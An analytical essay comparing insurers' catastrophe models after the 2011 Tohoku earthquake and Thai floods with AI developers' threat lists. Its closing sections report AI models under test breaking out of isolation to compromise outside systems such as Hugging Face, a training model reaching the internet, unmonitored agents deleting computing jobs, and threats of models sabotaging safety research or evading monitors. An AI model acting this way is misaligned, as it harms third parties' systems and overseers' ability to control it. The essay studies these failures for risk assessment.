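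Hazard maps had underestimated other earthquakes too. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China killed more than 80,000 people on a fault that mapmakers had rated as low hazard, and the 2010 Haiti earthquake also struck a fault with a low rating. In February 2011, the shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, was much stronger than the local map predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is biased, since it leaves out the places where nothing happened. In *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011), they had already proposed a fairer test, comparing each map's record with that of a map that spreads the hazard evenly over the region. They suspected that Japan's map would do worse than the even one, because the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had all happened in places with relatively low ratings.

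Mapmakers could have given McCaffrey's view some weight, though it would be unfair to expect them to adopt a minority view outright, and nobody could have predicted the date. Even a 10% chance that McCaffrey was right would have implied a magnitude 9 earthquake about once in 5,000 years. That rate is too low to change many premiums, but it would have put the earthquake in the event set, and someone would then have had to estimate its cost.

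### What the modellers got right

After an earthquake, modellers can estimate its cost without an event set. They enter the actual magnitude and location, correct the modelled shaking with readings from ground instruments, and trace the flooded area from satellite images. Such an estimate tests the damage curves and the data on insured buildings, but not the assumptions about which earthquakes can occur.

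The three firms' estimates of insured losses differed in scope as well as in size. AIR's figures come from AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* (2011).

| Date in 2011 | Firm | Estimated insured loss | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | AIR Worldwide | $20–30 billion | Property damage from shaking, fire and tsunami, after government contributions |
| Reported 1 April | EQECAT | $12–25 billion | Earthquake and tsunami |
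| 11 April | RMS | $21–34 billion | Property, including lost business income ($18–26 billion), and life insurance ($3–8 billion); no nuclear losses |

*From peril to system*, written by the reinsurer Swiss Re for the earthquake's fifteenth anniversary in 2026, puts the insured loss at about $35 billion and the total economic loss at about $210 billion. Williams (2021), in *A look back at the 2011 Great East Japan (Tohoku) Earthquake*, gives the same insured figure. The early estimates were very good. All three firms' ranges for the insured loss ended below $35 billion, but RMS was only $1 billion short, and it had put the economic loss at $200–300 billion three days after the earthquake.

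RMS's estimate of the total loss was more accurate than its estimates of the parts. Tabucchi and Grossi compared these estimates with the losses insurers reported a year later. Residential losses were $8.0 billion, against an estimate of $4.0–5.5 billion. Losses at the co-operatives that insure many farmers and other members were $10.7 billion, against $6.5–8.5 billion. Life insurance losses were $2.4 billion, against $3–8 billion. All three were outside their ranges, but they added up to $21.1 billion, which was within the combined range of $13.5–22.0 billion, so a correct total is weak evidence that the estimates behind it are correct.

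Jayanta Guin of AIR said at the webcast that the models had done "extremely well" at assessing losses after the event, but conceded that AIR's model had not included a magnitude 9.0 earthquake there. The damage estimates do seem to have been reasonably sound, but insurers had set their premiums and capital before the earthquake, using event sets that left out an earthquake of that size.

The models also omitted the tsunami. According to RMS, earthquake insurance in Japan generally covers tsunami damage too. AIR attributed $8.0–9.7 billion of its estimate to the tsunami and $11–21 billion to shaking and fire. Even with a magnitude 9 earthquake in the event set, a model that covered only shaking and fire would have missed around a third of the property loss.

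The modelling also left out liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, loose soil behave like a liquid. Guin called the damage severe, particularly around Tokyo Bay. RMS thought liquefaction had harmed infrastructure but contributed little to insured losses, so leaving it out probably mattered much less than leaving out the tsunami.

Insurers survived the disaster fairly comfortably. Swiss Re, whose own net loss was about $1.2 billion, reports that primary insurers remained solvent and paid their claims. Their contracts protected them more than their models did. Only about a quarter of Japanese households had earthquake cover from commercial insurers, and most policies paid less than the full cost of rebuilding. As a result, insurers paid only about a sixth of the economic loss.

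### What changed afterwards

The modelling firms soon raised the maximum magnitudes in their models. By September 2013, EQECAT was considering a maximum magnitude of 9 or more for subduction zones worldwide. AIR had already released a new model for Japan that simulated tsunamis and liquefaction. AIR had also learned from claims data that wooden buildings, which include most Japanese homes, were more vulnerable than it had thought. RMS later rebuilt its model of earthquakes and tsunamis in Japan.

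Japan's official mapmakers raised their estimates of earthquake rates for all the country's subduction zones. They also now allow for earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.2 on two other trenches, the Nankai Trough and the Kurile Trench, as Verisk, AIR's parent company, explained in 2021.

One correction lowered the estimated risk. Before 2011, modellers had no Japanese shaking data from earthquakes above about magnitude 8.5, so they extrapolated from smaller ones. The Tohoku recordings showed that shaking levels off at the largest magnitudes, and Verisk therefore lowered its estimate of extreme losses from giant earthquakes. A cautious modeller who had included a magnitude 9 earthquake before 2011 would probably have overestimated the damage from shaking, but that would still have been better than leaving the earthquake out.

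It is too early to know how good the new ceilings are. A map redrawn after an earthquake will fit that earthquake, and *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* compares this to shooting at a barn and then drawing the target around the bullet holes. A fair test needs new earthquakes and could take centuries. Marzocchi (2016) wrote that it was still unclear which subduction zones, if any, were more prone to giant earthquakes than others.

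Swiss Re is confident that the models have improved. They now include tsunamis and allow several connected parts of a fault to break at once. But it warns that a 1-in-200 loss is still only an estimate, and that "the next surprise is already somewhere in today's portfolio". Insurers divide risk into perils such as earthquake and flood, but power, transport and telecoms can all fail together, and a disaster in one country can cause claims from factories in another. Swiss Re has an interest in saying this, since it sells protection against this kind of uncertainty. Guin was more optimistic in 2013, when he said that a well-constructed model "will capture the full range of potential losses", but Swiss Re's position is easier to defend after Tohoku.

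Modellers had estimated the size of the largest possible earthquake, and their estimate was wrong. Swiss Re is too generous when it says that Tohoku and similar surprises "were not failures of the modelling", only reminders that models have boundaries, because the modellers chose this boundary themselves.

### A surprise inside a listed category

An auditor who checked in 2010 whether insurers had covered Japanese earthquakes would have found the peril on every list. The official map even included the trench that ruptured in 2011, with a magnitude and a probability for its segments. But one assumption in that entry excluded the worst earthquakes, even though the peril was still listed.

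Searching for new perils would not have fixed this. An "other" category of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed would not have fixed it either, unless the analysts had remembered to include extreme versions of familiar disasters as well as unfamiliar ones. A bound based on the list would have failed whether the 2011 earthquake is treated as a listed risk that someone assessed wrongly or as part of the unlisted remainder.

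Lists of AI threats contain similar assumptions. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons focuses on novices, for example, and Murray and colleagues leave out amateurs who attack critical infrastructure. Assessing threats one at a time is also like assuming that each segment of the trench would break alone. These simplifications may all be sensible, but a rating of "low" applies only to the cases they leave in.

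Trusting a ceiling too much can also make people less careful. The city of Kamaishi, on the Tohoku coast, had a $1.6 billion breakwater that collapsed when the tsunami struck. According to Stein and colleagues, 935 people died there, and many of them could have left after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were safe.

A developer could guard against this by recording, for each threat on its list, the worst case it considered, its evidence that nothing worse is possible, and any published estimate that disagrees. For the Japan Trench in 2010, such a record would have included a maximum magnitude of 8.4, based mainly on 450 years of history, next to McCaffrey's estimate of a 9.0 earthquake about every 530 years.

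## Perils left out of the models and losses through suppliers

The models included Japanese earthquakes, but no commercial model covered the huge flood in Thailand that insurers also had to pay for in 2011, the year of the Tohoku earthquake. Insurers also faced claims that year from undamaged factories that had stopped work because a supplier elsewhere could not deliver. Latchman (2014), of AIR Worldwide, recalls that the term "non-modelled risk" came into wide use after the disasters of 2010 and 2011.

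### Kinds of non-modelled risk

In 2014 the Association of British Insurers (ABI) published *Non-Modelled Risks*, a guide by 35 specialists from insurers, reinsurers, brokers, modelling firms and the Lloyd's of London market. The guide defines a non-modelled risk as any potential source of catastrophe loss, outside life insurance, that a company's use of existing models does not explicitly cover (Carrier Management, 2014). Whether a risk is non-modelled therefore depends on the company as well as on the science. If an insurer has policies in a flood-prone country and hasn't licensed the available flood model, flood is a non-modelled risk for that insurer but not for a rival that uses the model.

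The guide has four categories. The examples here come from the disasters of 2011.

| What the model leaves out | Example |
|---|---|
| A region or peril | River flooding in Thailand |
| A secondary peril or effect | The tsunami after the Tohoku earthquake |
| A class or line of business | Marine cargo in Japanese ports |
| A type of coverage | Income lost because a supplier suffered damage |

The science needed to fill the tsunami gap already existed. As Bevere, Enz and colleagues explain in *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2011* (2012), written for Swiss Re, scientists and engineers used tsunami models widely, but insurers had never explicitly built one into their earthquake models, even after the Sumatra tsunami of 2004.

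Insurers can miss losses in whole lines of business because one disaster can trigger claims on many kinds of policy. After the Tohoku earthquake, AIR Worldwide updated its Japanese earthquake model, which now covers cargo, ships, aviation and personal accident insurance as well as buildings. An insurer that modeled only its building policies could have estimated those losses perfectly and still underestimated its total loss.

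None of the four categories is for causes that nobody has identified. The definition arguably includes them, but the guide's methods for finding gaps (examining current and future exposures, analysing past claims and asking experts) all start from something people already know. An insurer can find a country with no model by comparing its policies with its models, but it has no comparable list that would reveal a cause nobody has thought of.

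The ABI treats uncertainty in a model's output as separate from non-modelled losses. According to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*, it accepts that this uncertainty is considerable but regards it as a question of validating the model's accuracy. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, instead counts non-modelled losses among the five main reasons for uncertainty within catastrophe models in its guide, as Insurance Business' *LMA unveils new catastrophe modelling guide* reports.

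The ABI's division seems safer for setting a bound, because a wide margin of error around modelled losses doesn't account for omitted ones. But some cases, such as the Tohoku earthquake, don't fit neatly into either category.

The instructions for a Bank of England reporting form avoid the problem by requiring insurers to report all the losses that could arise from each listed peril, whether or not their models explicitly cover them. An insurer whose model left out tsunamis would have to add tsunami losses to its earthquake figure, however it classified the omission. The form also has a column for all other natural perils combined.

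The term "secondary peril" also causes confusion. ClimateWise, an insurance industry group, finds three meanings in use: a peril that is usually less frequent or severe than others, one that results from another event, and one that is "less well and less widely modelled". The last meaning is somewhat circular, since a peril can become secondary just because modellers have neglected it. The Thai floods were a secondary peril in that sense, although Bevere and colleagues list them as the most expensive freshwater flood insurers had ever paid for.

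### The Thailand floods of 2011

The floods lasted for months, killed more than 800 people and forced over 14,000 businesses to close. *Thailand Flood 2011 One Year Retrospective* (2012), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, shows that the hazard was well known. The Chao Phraya river flows to Bangkok across a plain that often floods, and records of its yearly high-water mark at Ayutthaya, upstream of the city, go back to 1831. From these records, the broker estimates that a flood like 1942's comes about once in 100 years, and one like 1995's about once in 50. The river can carry roughly 3,000 cubic metres a second through Bangkok. In 1995 the flow upstream peaked at about 5,000, and the excess spread over the plain.

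A specialist told Insurance Journal (2012) that Thailand had produced no major flood loss before 2011 that might have drawn insurers' attention. The specialist said that insurers were "simply fooled by historical experience" and that the 2011 flood was not a "black swan".

This experience was misleading. None of the country's industrial parks had flooded in the previous 40 years, and in 1995 their dykes had kept the water out. But even if a flood high enough to get past the dykes had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, there would be about a 45% chance of going 40 years without one. Also, the record showed only that the dykes had held against past floods. Guy Carpenter cites reports that in 2011 nobody brought in heavy machinery to raise the dykes, for fear of damaging them. Workers used sandbags instead, and these gave way.

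A modest increase in rain can cause a much larger increase in flooding. At one observatory upstream, a normal rainy season brings 1,192 millimetres of rain, of which about 842 evaporate and 350 run off into the rivers. Guy Carpenter estimates that the runoff in 2011 was about 860 millimetres, with little change in evaporation. That implies about 1,700 millimetres of rain, 43% more than normal, but the runoff was nearly two and a half times normal. An insurer that looked only at how unusual the rain might be would have underestimated the flood.

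Dam operators also affected the flood. They released little water from two large upstream reservoirs in the months before the worst storms, and by October nearly all the country's dams were full. Guy Carpenter thinks there was too much water for the system to manage in any case, but that the late releases may have made the flood worse. A good flood model would have needed assumptions about how people operate dams and defend dykes, as well as about rain.

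The water reached seven large industrial estates, where Thai and foreign companies had put factories for electronics and car parts close together. Insurance Times reported that only about 1% of homeowners and small businesses bought flood cover, but most industrial and large commercial policies were "all-risk" policies, which cover any cause of damage they do not exclude. An insurer whose model left out floods could therefore take on Thai flood risk without deciding to, simply by not listing floods among the exclusions.

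Swiss Re put the insured exposure in the industrial areas at about $20 billion, according to Artemis, a news service for reinsurance investors. An insurer could in principle have worked out its own share before the flood by adding up the policies it had sold on the plain. The ABI guide recommends this kind of mapping as one of four ways to quantify a non-modelled risk, along with expert judgement, statistics and extending the use of an existing model. An insurer can do this without estimating how often floods occur, but it needs good records of what it has covered and where. The rating agency AM Best, quoted by Asia Insurance Review, found a general lack of data on Thai exposures.

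### How the Thai loss grew

While some of the estates were still under water, Swiss Re estimated the insurance industry's total loss at $8–11 billion. By February 2012, Bevere and colleagues put it at $12 billion. In October 2012, Guy Carpenter estimated $15–20 billion, according to Insurance Post's *Guy Carpenter probes causes of Thailand flood losses*. More than a decade later, the lawyers Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues still put the loss at over $15 billion.

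The bottom of Guy Carpenter's range was $4 billion above the top of Swiss Re's. Early on, AM Best had suggested $20 billion, which Artemis thought was probably too high. That figure was the upper end of the later range.

For Tohoku, a much larger disaster, the top of RMS's early range was only $1 billion below the eventual loss. One likely reason for the difference is that modellers already had damage curves and property data for Japanese earthquakes, while Thai insurers had less information. AM Best also blamed the length of the floods and the complexity of lost-income claims. Leaving a peril out of the models can therefore make its cost harder to estimate even after the disaster.

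No reinsurer seems to have been in danger. Swiss Re expected to pay about $600 million, and Munich Re about €500 million before tax, according to ProgramBusiness' *Munich Re Expects Losses from Thai Floods to Hit $670M* (2011). A Munich Re board member described Thailand as "a wake-up call".

Modellers concentrate on "hot spots", where they expect the largest losses. *Catastrophe models Traps and pitfalls*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, cites floods in Thailand and Australia and an earthquake in New Zealand as reminders that "cold spots" can add up. If there were twenty cold spots, each with a 1 in 100 annual chance of a multibillion-dollar disaster, at least one such disaster would strike in about 18% of years.

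### Whether insurers got better at this

Modellers moved quickly to fill the gaps that had just caused losses. Impact Forecasting, a modelling firm, planned to release a Thai river flood model in November 2012, in time for insurers to use it in January contract renewals. Swiss Re built a tsunami model for Japan and was looking to extend it to other coasts, from Chile to the western United States.

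AIR Worldwide also began to supply "extreme disaster scenarios", which are unlikely but scientifically plausible events that its usual simulations may not include. One is an earthquake that breaks four segments of Japan's Nankai Trough together, with an estimated insured loss of ¥25 trillion, nearly nine times the Tohoku loss at 2011 exchange rates. The company deliberately gives these scenarios no probability, so an insurer can use them to test whether it would survive a given disaster, but not to calculate how much to add to its expected loss.

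Progress elsewhere was slower. Training slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) still listed floods outside Europe, tsunamis and major aftershocks as non-modelled perils, eight years after all three had caused heavy losses. The slides are a simplified introduction, and some firms had models for these perils by then, but the slides suggest that a new actuary could still expect to find such gaps.

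The same slides listed infectious disease as a modelled peril shortly before COVID-19. A disease model can estimate deaths and medical claims without covering the income a restaurant loses when the government orders it to close, so an insurer could have listed the peril and still missed this loss. Lloyd's (2023) later assessed how well insurers in its market managed catastrophes other than natural ones. It found "pockets of excellence" alongside "areas for material improvement", and acknowledged that these risks are varied and change quickly.

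Thailand had another severe flood in November 2025. Over three days, 639 millimetres of rain fell, compared with a peak of 428 in 2011, according to Johnston and colleagues. Any modeller who had treated the 2011 rainfall as a worst case would have been wrong within 15 years. Heavier rain need not mean a larger insured loss, which Johnston and colleagues expected to depend on how long the flood lasted, which industrial areas it reached and how well the defences built since 2011 worked.

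All this suggests that insurers are good at modelling perils that have already surprised them, but the evidence that they have become better at finding new ones in advance is much weaker.

### How a supplier's damage becomes an insured loss

Business interruption insurance pays for income a company loses when damage to its own property stops it from working. After the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, it made up about half of the insurance payout to industrial facilities, and two-thirds in the pulp and paper industries, according to a Swiss Re study that Green (2012) describes in *Swiss Re*. A model that covered only physical damage would have left out those shares of the insured losses.

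Many models cover this kind of interruption because they already include the factory's location, how badly an earthquake would damage it and roughly how long repairs would take. Contingent business interruption is harder to model because, as Haynes Boone's *How can policyholders prepare for predicted increase of earthquakes* points out, the damaged supplier or customer may be in a region far from the company's own buildings.

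In March 2011 General Motors announced that it would temporarily shut a truck plant in Louisiana because the Tohoku disaster had left it short of parts from Japan (Nishihara, Nii and Tomihari, 2011, *The Great Tohoku Earthquake*). The plant was thousands of miles from the earthquake and was undamaged. If a company in this position has contingent cover and the policy's conditions are met, its insurer has to pay for the lost income.

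The size of the claim depends mostly on how long the disruption lasts. Suppose a factory earns $2 million a day, has enough parts in stock for 20 days, and finds a new supplier 60 days after a disaster. It stands idle for 40 days. If the policy doesn't cover the first 10 of these, the insurer owes 30 × $2 million = $60 million. If finding a new supplier takes twice as long, 120 days, the factory is idle for 100 days and the claim triples to $180 million.

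A standard catastrophe model would give a loss of zero in both cases. It would correctly show no shaking at the factory's address, but the insurer has never entered the locations of the factory's suppliers.

Even a company willing to supply this information might struggle to do so. About 10% of Volvo's parts came from 33 Japanese suppliers, seven of them in the disaster area. The 10% figure is a poor measure of how much production was at risk, because a car that lacks one essential part can't be finished. An insurer would need to know which parts each supplier made, how large Volvo's stocks were and who else could make the parts. The 33 suppliers also had their own suppliers, whose addresses Volvo may not have known.

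One of the seven was on the edge of the security zone around the damaged nuclear plant. A supplier there might have been unable to work even if its building was intact. Insurance might not have covered the resulting losses, because many policies require physical damage. So even an insurer that knew all of Volvo's suppliers would have had to check its policy wording to estimate its losses.

The Thai floods had similar effects. According to Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand's devastating 2011 floods*, the country made about a quarter of the world's hard disk drives. Flooding cut the output of major producers such as Western Digital, and drive prices nearly doubled worldwide. Toyota also lost production and revenue. Guy Carpenter judged the effect on production similar to that of the Tohoku earthquake earlier that year, although the insured loss was less than half as large.

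Swiss Re's study concluded that business interruption, contingent business interruption and soil liquefaction contribute significantly to insurers' costs but have been "traditionally undervalued in loss modeling". Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the company considered earthquake models generally quite accurate on immediate physical damage. Accurate predictions of damage to buildings are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict an insurer's total loss.

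### When one event causes two losses

An insurer that learned about contingent losses might add them to its model as a separate entry. This would correct the model's estimate of the average loss but could still leave its estimate of extreme losses far too low.

Suppose an insurer covers a disk-drive factory near Bangkok and a computer factory in Texas that buys all its drives from that factory. Each policy has a 0.6% chance a year of costing $100 million. If the insurer models the two losses as independent, its results are in the first column below. If one flood in Thailand would cause both losses, the second column is correct.

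| | Independent risks | One flood causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Chance of any loss | 1.196% | 0.6% |
| Chance of losing $200 million | 0.0036% | 0.6% |
| 1-in-200 loss | $100 million | $200 million |

Expected losses add whether or not the risks are independent, so the first row is the same in both cases. An insurer that checked only its average loss would therefore not notice if it had wrongly assumed independence. But the chance of losing $200 million is about 1 in 28,000 if the risks are independent and 1 in 167 if they are not.

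The 1-in-200 figure does not always reveal it either. If each policy had a 0.4% chance of a loss, the 1-in-200 loss would be $100 million with independent risks. With a shared flood it would be zero, because the insurer would lose money only once in 250 years. The insurer would appear safer with the shared flood, even though the worst case would be 250 times more likely.

Disasters can also cluster in time, because one earthquake makes others more likely. By 16 March 2011, five days after the Tohoku earthquake, Japan had recorded 4 aftershocks above magnitude 7 and 48 above magnitude 6. Swiss Re's head of earthquake risk, Balz Grollimund, told Green that models based on long-term averages are "out of their comfort zone" in the months or years after a large earthquake. The New Zealand earthquake of February 2011, which cost insurers about $12 billion, followed a larger one in the same region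 five months earlier.

Insurance contracts have to define what counts as one event. Japan's home earthquake insurance scheme treats all earthquakes within 72 hours as a single event with one payment limit. The magnitude 7.2 aftershock on 7 April came well after that period, so it counted as a separate event. A limit per event therefore gives less protection when one disaster sets off several.

Japan's solvency rules also calculated an earthquake risk and a typhoon risk for each insurer, but counted only the larger. This simplification is reasonable if both rarely strike in the same year, but in September 2011 Typhoon Roke added $1.2 billion of insured losses to the $35 billion from that year's earthquake. The simplification probably did little harm in 2011 because the typhoon losses were comparatively small, but it would have mattered much more if both disasters had been large.

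### Dependence between AI threats

The sabotage threat model in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes dependence between threats. Anthropic worries about sabotage mainly because it could make a later catastrophe more likely, for example if a model tampered with safety research. In the report's illustration, sabotage raises the likelihood of the other major catastrophes by 50%, so its expected harm is about half as large as theirs.

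How much this adds to total risk depends on how likely the sabotage is. Suppose the other catastrophes have a combined chance of 0.2% a year, which sabotage would raise to 0.3%. If there is a 10% chance that sabotage has happened, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 0.21%, barely above the original 0.2%. If sabotage made the catastrophes ten times as likely, it would be 0.38%. Anthropic's example is an increase of "50%+", which doesn't rule out the larger effect.

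Sabotage could also distort the ratings. Anthropic notes in its recommendations for the industry that models used inside AI companies might manipulate the evidence used to assess the safety of their successors. A single act of sabotage could then increase the danger from several threats while making that danger look smaller.

Automated research could affect even more categories. Anthropic says that extreme acceleration in AI progress would put "a very broad set of risks on the table", including risks outside the report. Automated research is therefore both a listed threat and a possible cause of many unlisted ones, so a mistake in its rating would matter far beyond its own category.

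In February, Anthropic rated this threat "very low" because it judged that its best model was far from able to automate research fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that this argument overlooks how research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. The objection became more pressing in August, when, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, though it did not think the pace had doubled.

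The August report also raised the sabotage rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the systems that screen for dangerous requests. By Anthropic's account of sabotage, the higher rating also matters for the other threats.

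The February report's caveat about "acceleration dynamics" concerns the possibility that Anthropic speeds up other AI developers. Competitors might train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, learn from leaks or from studying those models, or benefit from the investment that Anthropic's commercial success attracts. They could then build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's with weaker safeguards. Anthropic calls these factors "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk, though it admits they are hard to quantify.

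It is also unclear whether acceleration is harmful overall. Faster progress gives researchers less time to study dangerous systems and governments less time to adapt. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or make it more likely that developers build very capable AI with today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Both sets of considerations are reasonable, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

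This part of the report most resembles a loss through a supplier, because the harm would begin at a company other than the one being assessed. Anthropic gives industry-wide ratings, but they assume that every developer has models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The caveat is about developers whose practices are worse. Tests of Anthropic's own models can't measure that risk, just as an inspection of the Louisiana truck plant could not have found the weakness in its supply of Japanese parts.

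## AI incidents compared with the lists

AI developers have had no catastrophes to learn from, but they disclosed a number of incidents and near misses in 2025 and 2026. Each is a small test of a threat list, since we can check whether the developer had listed the threat and described its route beforehand, and whether the safeguards it relied on operated.

| Incident | Threat listed? | Route described? | Safeguards applied? |
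|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without biological-weapons classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Contractors used Anthropic models without permission, discovered April 2026 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Unnamed actors sought Claude's help with research that could have led to biological weapons, December 2025 to August 2026 | Yes | Probably | At least partly, since Anthropic found the attempts |
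| OpenAI models under test compromised Hugging Face's systems, disclosed July 2026 | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic models under test gained access to outside systems, from April 2026 | Yes | Partly | No |
| An Anthropic model took unauthorised actions online in a British government test, reported August 2026 | Yes | Partly | No; testers had reduced them on purpose |
| Unmonitored agents at Anthropic deleted other computing jobs, reported August 2026 | Only if deliberate | No | No |
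| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet, 20 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spyware vendors and propaganda groups misused Claude, December 2025 to August 2026 | No | No | Other safeguards only |
| Users of chatbots and companion services came to harm | No | No | Other safeguards only |

In eight of the ten cases, the developer had listed the threat at least in part, but it had clearly or probably described the route in only two. So developers mostly had the right categories but did not foresee how incidents would arise within them, which is also how the Tohoku earthquake surprised insurers.

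The eight out of ten figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A heading as broad as "misalignment" covers almost anything a model does wrong, so incidents can usually be fitted under a heading afterwards. Developers also tend to find the kinds of incidents they look for. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's monitors check its internal agents for sabotage, weakened security, serious departures from what the user wanted, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to eight listed routes to catastrophe. In the same review, thezvi suggests adding anything the monitor can't make sense of, which seems a good idea because incidents from unlisted threats are otherwise less likely to be noticed.

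Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic asked one of its own models to check a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report against internal documents. The model objected that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic published the objection but not the incident. OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, according to Collins's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026). Nearly all the known incidents come from these two companies, perhaps only because they have disclosed more than their competitors.

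The incidents are good evidence of whether safeguards were working, but none was a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence of how often a failure would cause one.

### The missing biology classifiers

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. On its Fable 5 model, these screening systems pass dangerous requests to a model with less knowledge of biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic first released models with classifiers of this kind in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

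The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers it worries about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, the company's usual reviews could not have found the problem.

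After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model read everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately seek dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained material that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

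This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided the model flagged the right conversations, but less so about the company's risk assessment. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap was still open and nobody had considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". An outsider could have checked every argument in the February report without finding the error, because the report didn't mention the platforms.

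The risk from such a gap depends on how many attackers know about it. Unlike earthquakes, which don't depend on what a catastrophe model leaves out, attackers can look for gaps in safeguards. In an invented example, classifiers prevent 95% of successful misuse, and 1% of would-be attackers happen to use a platform without them. The remaining risk is 0.99 × 5% + 1% = 5.95% of what it would be with no classifiers, compared with 5% if there were no gap. But if half of the attackers learn about the gap and use that platform, the remaining risk is 0.5 × 5% + 50% = 52.5%, more than ten times the intended level.

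Anthropic sensibly concluded from the discovery that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already learned of another problem on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outside tip alerted it that a few contractors were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

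### Models that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

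Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its test records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that these models had not technically escaped, because they had internet access by accident. The accident was a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access.

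OpenAI had meanwhile paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. But on 20 September, a model in training reached the public internet and used a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument that the training was safe) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the training environments offline, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

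The September incident is the clearest case of a developer describing a route in advance and still being wrong about it. OpenAI had considered internet access and had just spent weeks trying to prevent it, but showing that there won't be another failure is much harder than fixing the last one. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

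OpenAI and Anthropic classified these incidents somewhat differently. OpenAI groups the Hugging Face incident with "other misaligned model activity" and also called the German forum incident a misalignment. In September it disclosed six more incidents, which *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes as misalignment. For the model that reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI emphasised a gap in its network controls.

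In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One is recklessness, since the models were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when the models found evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. Anthropic adds that the test was partly at fault, because Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

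The classification matters for estimating risk. If only the test environment was at fault, a better environment solves the problem and the rating for misaligned models can stay the same. If a model was willing to attack real systems, it may be just as willing in another setting. Anthropic is right to separate the two. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited the incidents when it raised its misalignment rating.

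The incidents fit the companies' lists only loosely. OpenAI tracked cyber capability, but its own framework treated the undermining of safeguards as a subject for research, and it listed loss of control only in the framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic's sabotage threat includes models that exploit security flaws on their own initiative. But its eight detailed routes cover actions such as corrupting safety research, planting hidden flaws to help later models, and escaping to operate independently, and none describes a model breaking into a stranger's systems just to finish a test.

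thezvi objects that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm, while most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to something else the models were doing. An accident at Anthropic supports the objection. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and it started further agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where nobody was monitoring them. They deleted other jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic's threat model excludes honest mistakes, but a capable enough agent could do a lot of harm through one.

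The cybersecurity tests also combined dangers that developers usually assess separately, so testing for one listed threat made another more likely. The models were good at attacking computers and prone to exceeding their instructions, and evaluators had reduced the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic notes that such tests reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

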